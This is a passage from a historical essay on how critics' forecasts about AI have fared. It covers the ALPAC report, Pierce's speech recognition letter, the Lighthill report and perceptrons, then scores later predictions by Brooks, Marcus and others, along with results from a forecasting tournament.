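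The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a program could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for people only because they know a great deal about the world. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he called the idea "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. He granted that a machine might infer such facts instead of storing them, but said nobody had a serious plan for making it infer them in the situations where a person would.

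Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four reduces these to 81 (3⁴). The remaining choices are the hardest, even though the job looks almost finished. He expected a few percent of the work to stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

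Bar-Hillel had shown that nobody knew how to give a machine the necessary knowledge, but he had not shown that it was impossible. In the same paper he ruled out fully automatic high-quality translation only for the foreseeable future, but two years later he wrote that machine quality would "never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to advise the three American agencies funding machine translation research: the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation. John R. Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired it. *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC's report, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It printed samples from four systems, one of which had translated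 the guinea pigs in a Russian article on space biology as "maritime piglets". In a reading test on physics texts, people given raw machine output read 21 percent more slowly than those given human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

Much of the committee's case was economic. Human editors could repair the output, but the edited translations cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 words, while outside translators charged $33. There was also no shortage of translators. The national employment service in Washington had about 500 registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee admitted that it might have taken a different attitude if there had been a pressing need. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, agreed that machine translation was useless at the time without editing, but was convinced that fully automatic translation would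 someday be feasible and economical.

The committee said that the government had spent some $20 million in ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts spending on American translation research nearer $12–13 million, because much of the rest probably went on computer equipment. Pierce also proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The government had been spending about $2 million a year, so he was not asking it to abandon the field. But the public and most scientists heard only that machine translation was hopeless. Hutchins reports that substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, and that interest in the subject became "almost shameful".

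The ALPAC report did not cause all of the decline. The projects at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended by 1964, and the Georgetown project, whose results the report criticised, had received no money after 1963. Two other American projects continued into the 1970s.

Rough machine translation became useful quite soon. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed Systran, a system of dictionaries and hand-written rules. One of the four systems that ALPAC sampled was probably Systran's forerunner. The US Air Force began using Systran in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976, but people still had to edit anything that needed to read well.

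Better translation came from a different approach. In 1987 a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek began to treat translation as a problem of probability. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives the formula. For a French sentence *F*, the program looks for the English sentence *E* that makes this product as large as possible:

P(*F* | *E*) × P(*E*)

The first factor is the probability that a translator would turn *E* into *F*, which the group estimated from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, published in both languages. The second is the probability that someone would write *E* in the first place, so it favours natural English. Nobody has to write translation rules. An anonymous reviewer rejected the group's first results in 1988, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science." Bar-Hillel had been sceptical too, and his longer survey, *The Present Status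 of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), had a section on the "overestimation of statistics".

Google put free statistical translation on the web in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. Current language models can translate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box correctly. Weaver was closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel thought, since a network does use the surrounding words, but it can do so only because it has learned what toy boxes and pens are like from a vast amount of other text. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, though he did not foresee that a machine could learn it without anyone writing the encyclopedia.

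### Speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. According to Furui (2015), whose article has the same title, the letter's main argument was that much of what people think they hear comes from memory and expectation. On a noisy train, for example, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's.

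Pierce was also scathing about the researchers. In passages quoted in Liberman's 2010 obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, he compared most of them to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they would build an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything reliable from it. He wrote, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." The letter's abstract, reprinted in 2021 slides from the IEEE, an engineering association, is much milder: "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away." This forecast, made in 1969, was correct.

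According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research. Pierce left in 1971, and a few years later Fumitada Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, helped restart the work. James Flanagan, who led it, said in an interview that it began in about 1974 (Speech Technology, *James L. Flanagan, Recipient of the 2005 IEEE Medal of Honor*). Flanagan's superiors gave him little support, but in 1992 AT&T put a speech recogniser into its telephone network, and a colleague said in IEEE Spectrum's *Sultan of Sound* that it "paid off hugely".

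Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, because most American researchers outside IBM worked only on very limited problems or avoided the field. But in 1971 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, started a five-year project on understanding speech, with a budget of $15 million, according to EBSCO's *Speech Recognition Machines Master One Thousand Words*. The agency then stopped funding such research for about ten years.

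IBM started its own speech recognition project in 1972. As Jelinek recalled, the company worried that computers might soon be so powerful that customers would stop wanting better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. While working on the project, Jelinek's group developed the method it later applied to translation. The program searched for the words *W* that maximized P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*), where *A* is the recorded sound.

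To estimate P(*W*), the group counted how often each word followed the two words before it in a large collection of text. This creates a difficulty, because a speaker may well use three words in a row that never occur together in the collection. If the program gave such a sequence a probability of zero, it would be certain to get it wrong. The group therefore blended the three-word frequencies with those for pairs and single words:

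P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) = *λ*₃*f*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) + *λ*₂*f*(*w*₃ | *w*₂) + *λ*₁*f*(*w*₃)

By 1984 IBM had a system called Tangora that could transcribe dictation almost as fast as someone spoke. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and users had to train it to their own voices and pause after every word. In 2016 Microsoft reported that a neural network system had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls.

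The factor P(*W*) does roughly what Pierce said listeners do, which is to use expectations about language to make up for unclear sounds. He had identified what the machines lacked, but was wrong to think they would need a native speaker's intelligence to get it, since a table of word counts was enough for a useful dictation machine.

The optimists' forecasts were not much better. Around 1990, when asked how long speech systems would take to match human listeners, Furui said another twenty years. Twenty-five years later, he wrote that many systems were useful but none was close to human performance, and he thought researchers should reread Pierce.

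### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Lighthill, famous for his work on fluid dynamics, submitted his survey *Artificial Intelligence* to Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research at British universities. He presented it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved in principle of advanced automation and of using computers to study the nervous system. He thought a third category, which he called "building robots", was worthwhile only if it helped the other two. Most of what researchers considered central to AI fell into this third category.

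His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program searching for a proof has ten possible moves at every step, a twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to check. Programs that worked on small problems would therefore fail on large ones. Dreyfus pointed out that an optimist could reply that search methods might improve. If a better method narrows the choice to two moves at each step, only 2²⁰ sequences remain, or about a million.

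The council published the survey in 1973 in the *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, with comments by other scientists, including Donald Michie, who led robotics research at Edinburgh, and the psychologist N. S. Sutherland. McCarthy made the most useful criticism. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that what they called a heuristic was normally a device for reducing it. He granted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

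McCarthy's larger complaint was that Lighthill's categories left out the main purpose of AI, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether a person or a machine does it. Lighthill had cited automatic landing systems as a case where ordinary engineering did better than AI. McCarthy replied that those systems had radio signals to follow and a runway guaranteed to be clear, and that AI would be needed to find a dirt strip and land among cows and potholes.

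He acknowledged that AI had problems. He wrote that too many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and announced that it had worked, without explaining how. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. His criticism resembles Pierce's complaint about experiences and experiments.

Neither man foresaw how programs would deal with the combinatorial explosion in chess. McCarthy believed that master-level play would require programs to recognise patterns as well as search. He lost a £250 bet that depended on much stronger chess programs arriving by 1978. But Deep Blue won in 1997 mostly by very fast search. McCarthy's view fits Go better. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with neural networks that suggested promising moves and judged positions. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also used a neural network to guide its search, solved three of the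 six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Better programs would not have removed all of Lighthill's doubts about AI research. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. On that view, research into intelligence for its own sake was a doubtful investment even if the combinatorial explosion could be controlled. Agar also shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although he described his report as independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this steer "quite a strong" one and says the council was worried about costs. The report is therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because the council had already influenced the advice it would act on.

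British AI research slowed sharply, and many people blame the report. In 1983, after Japan announced its Fifth Generation Project, the British government launched the Alvey programme, a joint effort with industry worth about £350 million. It covered computing in general, but AI was one of its main subjects.

### Neural networks after 1969

In 1969, Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons could not do certain simple tasks, and in the usual account, neural network research then collapsed. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in a 1996 article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, that readers could take the proofs either as a reason to give up or as a reason to find a way of training more layers. In his view, the first interpretation became the official one because symbolic AI was then becoming an established field with its own laboratories, funding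 and authority.

Several groups had also left before the book came out. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built perceptron-like machines, turned in 1966 to Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with symbolic methods. Bernard Widrow at Stanford, after failing to find a good way to train several layers, applied his learning rule to filtering signals, where it worked very well. Frank Rosenblatt, the field's best-known advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971. The book can't have caused all of this, though its main results had circulated for years before publication and may have influenced some of the people who left early. It probably did more to keep newcomers away than to make existing researchers leave.

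If more people had been working on neural networks, the missing procedure might have caught on much sooner, because someone would have been more likely to notice Paul Werbos's work. His 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard described essentially the same way of calculating errors backwards, but hardly anyone applied it to neural networks until the mid-1980s.

By the late 1990s, networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had developed at Bell Labs were reading several million bank cheques a day. Of the four cases, this is the clearest success for the criticised approach itself. These networks had more layers and a better training procedure than the criticised ones, but they still learned by adjusting connection strengths.

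### How a forecast of failure can bring failure about

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a sound bank. Depositors hear a false rumour that the bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money, and it fails. A forecast about research can work in much the same way. If funders believe a problem is hopeless, they stop paying people to work on it. Students then choose other subjects, and nobody collects the data or builds the tools that a later attempt would need.

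When funders act on a critic's prediction, they can make it much more likely to come true. Suppose a problem is solvable, and 100 researchers together have a 5 percent chance of solving it each year. A critic predicts that nobody will solve it within twenty years. If funding continues, the critic has a 36 percent chance of being right. If funders believe the prediction and keep only ten researchers, and the yearly chance falls proportionally, to 0.5 percent, the critic's chance of being right rises to 90 percent, even though the problem is no harder than before.

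Anyone who later counts this prediction as correct is giving the critic credit for a result of the funding cut. Years without a solution after the cut are also weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable, because researchers did less work on it.

A critic can avoid this by making the forecast conditional, for example that researchers will miss a given target by 1990 even if they receive $2 million a year. If the money stops in 1970, the forecast should count as neither right nor wrong. If a forecast has no such condition, the best check is what happened where funding continued.

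For ALPAC, this check mostly supports the critics. Research continued in Europe and Japan, but in the next twenty years nobody there achieved fully automatic translation of general texts at the level of a good translator. From the late 1970s until the early 1990s, the European Community funded a large project, Eurotra, which never produced a working system. More American money for similar methods would probably not have changed much. The check gives less support to Pierce's letter on speech, since IBM went ahead with speech research and had a usable but limited dictation system fifteen years later.

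This check also makes it harder for defenders to blame every failure on a lack of money. Cyc and Eurotra were both well funded, so that excuse is weak in their case.

### Cuts that ended methods that never worked

These four cases are a biased sample. They are famous partly because people later reached the goals, or revived the method, that critics had written off. Few people write the history of a hopeless project that funders cut, so these cases don't show that cuts are usually mistaken.

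Even in these cases, much of the work that funders stopped relied on methods that never solved the problem. The speech recognisers that Pierce attacked used banks of electronic filters to detect each sound's characteristic frequencies and fixed logic to identify it. Researchers replaced them with stored templates in the 1970s, statistical models in the 1980s and deep networks after 2010. Hand-written rules never produced general translation of the quality that Bar-Hillel had in mind. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* describes the computing power and data available to the first translation systems as "comically small". Another decade of grants would not have supplied the data that later came from the web. Hutchins, a critic of ALPAC, agrees that its scepticism was justified and that translation quality at the time did not warrant the money.

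A funder can also be right to stop even if somebody solves the problem forty years later. The agencies that set up ALPAC wanted cheaper translations of Russian papers, and they could get those by hiring some of the 500 translators who were looking for work.

Funders did damage when they treated a judgement about one method as a judgement about a whole field. ALPAC tried to prevent this by recommending funding for linguistics, but had little success. American speech research recovered after Charles Wayne found a way to answer Pierce's complaint. In 1986 he started a programme at DARPA (formerly ARPA) in which every group worked on the same task with the same data, and an automatic test scored the results. Some researchers said it was like being back in kindergarten, but the scores let funders see whether a method was improving. Liberman credits the scores with sustaining funding for decades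 while small improvements added up. If ARPA had set such tests in 1969, it could have dropped the worst methods without abandoning the problem.

The intervals in the table start from the main criticism in each case, which came in 1966 for translation, 1969 for speech and neural networks, and 1973 for British AI.

| | Machine translation | Speech recognition | British AI | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
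| Problem cited | Translation needs knowledge of the world | Listeners rely on knowledge of the language | Combinatorial explosion | Limits of one-layer perceptrons and no dependable way to train more layers |
| Decision and money | US funding mostly stopped for about 20 years, after $12–20 million in ten years | Bell Labs stopped for several years. ARPA spent $15 million from 1971, then paused for about ten years | Support for pure AI shrank. The £350 million Alvey programme helped revive it in 1983 | No single decision. Researchers and funders moved to symbolic AI |
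| Years until practical success | 4 for rough translation, about 50 for good general translation | 23 for AT&T's telephone system, 47 for matching transcribers on recorded calls | 24 in chess, 43 in go, 51 for olympiad proofs | 17 for a widely used training procedure, about 25 for reading cheques |
| What solved it | Statistics from translated texts, then neural networks | Statistics of sounds and word sequences, then neural networks | Faster search in chess, search guided by neural networks elsewhere | Training through several layers, more data and faster computers |
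| Did the criticised approach succeed? | For rough translation. A different one did the rest | No, a different one did | Yes in chess. Elsewhere, in combination with neural networks | Yes, in an extended form |

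## How long-range predictions by critics have fared

Critics' predictions can now be checked against nearly seventy years of forecasts, a record that barely existed when officials cut AI funding around 1970. Many of these forecasts are long-range, meaning they cover what AI will or will not do ten or more years ahead, and it is easy to score them too harshly or too generously.

### Rules for scoring

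A scorer should start with the forecaster's published words, because people retell predictions in stronger or weaker forms. Greenblatt, for example, remembered Dreyfus saying that computers would never be any good at chess. Armstrong and colleagues warn that forecasters also revise their memories of their own predictions once they know the outcome. They mention Schopenhauer's tricks for winning arguments, the first of which is to broaden an opponent's claim and narrow one's own.

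The prediction also needs a target and either a date or the word "never". The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2025 that the dexterity of working robots would "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This prediction gives a date but no threshold for "pathetic", and Brooks noted that robot hands could improve markedly and still be pathetic.

A prediction that AI will never do something can be proved wrong but not proved right. If someone collects a hundred such predictions and scores only the settled ones, all of those will be wrong, even if ninety of the hundred are sound. A prediction such as "not before 2032" is fairer to both sides because it is confirmed if nothing happens by then. A forecaster can still make it safe by choosing a remote year, so it helps to know what other people expected at the time.

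People also tend to remember the predictions that failed most strikingly. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of a ten-person airliner that nobody would ever build a bigger one. Nobody collects more modest predictions, such as an engineer's remark that the plane would be big enough for a few years.

### Chess and Go

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They would be generally intelligent, and one might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to step outside the system one is working in. He gave no date, but his prediction ruled out a specialised champion at any time, and Deep Blue refuted it in 1997.

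Ernest Davis had already called the prediction thoroughly disproved after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, which Kasparov won in 1996. Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But he also thought the match proved Hofstadter profoundly right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back and finding the machine's weaknesses. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program won, which happened the following year. Chess matches can't test a claim that a human win supports but a human loss doesn't weaken.

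In February 1996 Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He had lowered his opinion of chess but kept his view of thought. In a 2023 interview he said that he had expected computers to take hundreds of years to come near the human mind, and that watching his core beliefs collapse was traumatic. This time he changed the forecast itself, which few critics have done so openly.

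After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at Go. AlphaGo did so 19 years later. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut said in 2016, according to the Deccan Herald. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s, had said in 1997 that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to recognise subtle patterns. He was largely right about what the old method lacked, but that limitation did not imply that a better method would take a hundred years.

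The chess player David Levy made a shorter-range prediction that fared much better. In 1968 Levy, then the Scottish champion, bet McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He won, and then won another bet for five more years. Levy recalls in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he later predicted 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world champion in a match. This was consistent with his earlier bets, because he had doubted only that computers would play that well soon.

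### What machines would never do with language

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued since 1990 that language belongs to a society and that nobody becomes fluent without taking part in that society. His book *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) claims that no computer will be fluent in a natural language, or pass a severe Turing test, unless it is fully embedded in human society. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Collins also claimed that gradually improving existing techniques would not embed a computer in society. He proposed copy-editing as a simpler test. A human editor who reads "I am going to misspell wierd to prove a point" leaves the mistake alone, but an ordinary spelling checker flags it.

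Language models pass the copy-editing test easily and are fluent by any everyday standard. In an experiment published in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges five minutes to converse with a person and a model at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. Collins had a more severe test in mind than a five-minute conversation, so that part of his claim is still open. He could defend the rest by saying that a model trained on the writing of millions of people is, in a sense, embedded in society. But that would mean gradual improvement of existing techniques was enough to embed it, which he had denied.

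Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, deserves credit for making a claim that was much easier to test. In a January 2022 interview, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. Everybody knows this, but LeCun believed that no text explains it, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Text-only models that OpenAI released later that year got it right. A model can presumably learn such things indirectly, from descriptions of trays, carts and earthquakes.

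In March 2023 he also predicted that five years later nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models, which produce text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. The five years end in 2028, but the leading chatbots still work this way.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith made the strongest claim. In *There Is No General AI* (2019), they argued that it was impossible "for mathematical reasons" to program a machine that could master the variety of human dialogue, though they allowed that computers might manage conversation in highly restricted contexts. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) extended the argument to general intelligence, which they held would require a mathematical model of the human mind and brain. They argued that systems this complex cannot be modelled well enough.

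Language models hold conversations on almost any subject, so the claim about dialogue, taken in its ordinary sense, has failed. These models don't contain the kind of model of the brain that Landgrebe and Smith thought necessary, so a network can learn to converse even if no one can write equations for a human brain. The claim about general intelligence hasn't been refuted, but its defenders can no longer cite open-ended conversation as something machines plainly can't do.

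### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT and founded several robot companies, has kept the most useful record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most were of the form "no earlier than" a given year, and others were "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks concluded that he had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

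Brooks's predictions about cars look better than the industry's. He collected twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen came due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not serve ten major American cities before 2025. Waymo, the leading company, was in five at the end of 2025. He had also predicted that they would not reach fifty of the hundred largest cities before 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked this prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty in 2027. He is very probably right, but strictly the prediction can't be scored as correct until the end of 2027.

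Brooks also had a clear, or nearly clear, miss. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary places in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. By his own account, Waymo had something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years before that date. Brooks does not count the prediction as an error, because remote workers help the cars when they get stuck. This help matters, since during a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars at dark traffic lights sent requests for human confirmation faster than staff could answer them, and the cars blocked intersections.

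Brooks's entry did not mention remote help, although most people in 2018 expected driverless cars to manage without it, and Waymo's cars have nobody in the driver's seat. Under the original wording, a better reason for not counting the service is that Waymo still chooses some of the pick-up points. Brooks does count Waymo-style services when he scores his fifty-city prediction. This makes that prediction more likely to fail, so he isn't cheating, but he should count the same service for both predictions or for neither.

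Brooks sometimes grades his own AI predictions too generously and sometimes too harshly. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this. He was right that the key idea would already be in print, but language models are deep learning, so the prediction as originally worded has not come true. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and he now calls this too optimistic because chatbots lack a proper lasting memory. Developers had added ways to carry information over from earlier conversations, so another scorer might have counted this prediction as correct.

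Brooks's predictions about robots in homes have held up best. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door before 2025, or one that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. In mid-2026 he reported that he had still seen neither. He had also predicted that robots able to help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028, and he now thinks they are much further away.

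Brooks explains his success by saying that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people confuse them. He also left some predictions out. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but wisely decided that he knew too little about it. His score therefore covers only the questions he chose to answer.

### Marcus's wall and his bets

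In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). The text is more cautious than the title, saying that deep learning may be running into the limits of scaling, "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Marcus cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. GPT-4 arrived a year later, and models have since improved greatly at reasoning and common sense. The title was wrong as a forecast that progress would soon stop. The claim in the text was hedged so heavily that it could hardly have been wrong, which is a reason not to give it much credit either.

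Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. It did argue that deep learning was only a small part of what trustworthy AI would need. That claim is still open and is getting harder to test, because developers have added new training methods and outside tools, and nobody has scaled the models of 2022 without making other changes.

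His bets are clearer. Elon Musk said in May 2022 that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029, and Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
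- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. Fortune (2022) reported that other people raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied a week after the offer. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three. This makes the bet harder for the optimist to win, though Marcus openly called it a later clarification.

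Marcus's predictions can't be confirmed until 2029 is over, though AI could disprove them sooner. His claim about proofs looks most likely to fail, since AI can now produce computer-checked proofs that run to millions of lines, but the claim covers "arbitrary" proofs, which is a demanding standard. The claim about code is a close call. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some programming jobs that would take a person years. At 90 percent reliability, it predicts success only on tasks that would take hours or days, and Marcus did specify "reliably". No robot is close to being able to cook in any kitchen. Marcus ordered his list from what most people find easiest to what takes the most expertise, and AI has come closest to doing the expert tasks at the end.

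On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed on a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, to be decided by a panel of judges. Brundage will receive $2,000 for charity if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and will pay $20,000 if it can't. He therefore needs to be at least 91 percent sure of winning (20,000/22,000) to expect to break even. Three of the tasks are Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so AI has to manage at least one of these even if it does the other seven. The list excludes cooking and other tasks that require a robot, where sceptics have been most successful.

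Marcus also makes yearly forecasts, and by his own count sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. In many of them he predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits or the false statements that "haunt" generative AI, which was likely over twelve months. His prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 was riskier, and *2025 in AI predictions*, which also scored other people's forecasts, marked it correct. His predictions about investment did worse. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. He then suggested that AI companies' valuations could well start to fall in 2025, but they rose.

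### Optimists under the same rules

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published four predictions that Simon had made in 1957. All four missed their ten-year deadline, including the one about chess. Another was that a computer would prove an important mathematical theorem. A program settled the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra, in 1996, but even if that result counts as important, it was 29 years late. Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do also failed, as did Minsky's 1967 prediction that AI would be solved "within a generation".

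*Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said he had been misquoted. The rule about original wording applies to optimists as well as critics, so this remark should not count against him without better evidence.

The same rule helps the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. Armstrong and colleagues judge the workshop proposal very wrong because the tasks it listed, such as using language and forming concepts, were far harder than the organisers expected. But the proposal promised only that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over a summer. Newell and Simon brought a program to the workshop that could prove theorems in logic, so on a literal reading the organisers were roughly right. Armstrong and colleagues are more convincing on credentials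 when they point out that the organisers were the best experts anyone could have asked in 1956 and Dreyfus was an outsider, yet his warnings about language and context turned out better than the experts' expectations.

More recent optimistic predictions have failed in the same way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus pointed out in his Nautilus essay that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton had drawn a conclusion about jobs from a claim about reading images, but a radiologist also has to consider the patient's history. In early 2025 the head of Salesforce announced an imminent "digital labor revolution" of AI agents. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes one such agent spending fourteen minutes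 trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

An optimist can also be wrong about the date but right about nearly everything else. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by the AI researcher Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 percent probability that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but by TRT Haber's count, AI solved two of these problems within three months in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. A sceptic who had predicted that it would take decades would have been off by much more than McLau was.

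The largest collection of older predictions comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found 257 made between 1950 and 2012. Only 95 gave a timeline for AI. Armstrong and colleagues found that these timelines varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, excluding dates after 2100. More than a third predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed.

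If people in every decade expect AI in about twenty years, most of them must be wrong. This is a good reason to distrust such predictions, but it doesn't show that AI will always be twenty years away. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 may turn out to be right, even if their reasons were no better than those of someone who said it in 1960. Armstrong and colleagues also explain why experience helped forecasters so little. Experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn how they did, but nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever seen it arrive.

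### Tournaments and surveys

The record of public predictions depends on who spoke and what others remember. A forecasting tournament avoids some of this selection by asking everyone the same questions in advance. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 89 were experts.

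One question was when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and the experts in the field 8.6 percent, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

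The Brier score measures how far off such forecasts were. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

One bad score proves little, because events with a probability of 2.3 percent happen about once in 43 times. But both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long passages. The superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent to the results that models achieved, and the experts assigned 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. If we treat all four as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average score is 0.82 and the experts'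 is 0.58. Both are much worse than the score for answering 50 percent every time. The four results are not independent, though, since they all come from the same rapid progress in language models.

The same participants were too optimistic about how fast industry would build equipment, although they had been too pessimistic about what AI could do on a test. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The participants also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they actually did.

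Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change, or of predicting that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. This is also the main reason not to be too impressed by sixteen correct yearly forecasts out of seventeen. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views about long-term risks, so even a good three-year record is little help in deciding whom to believe about the rest of the century.

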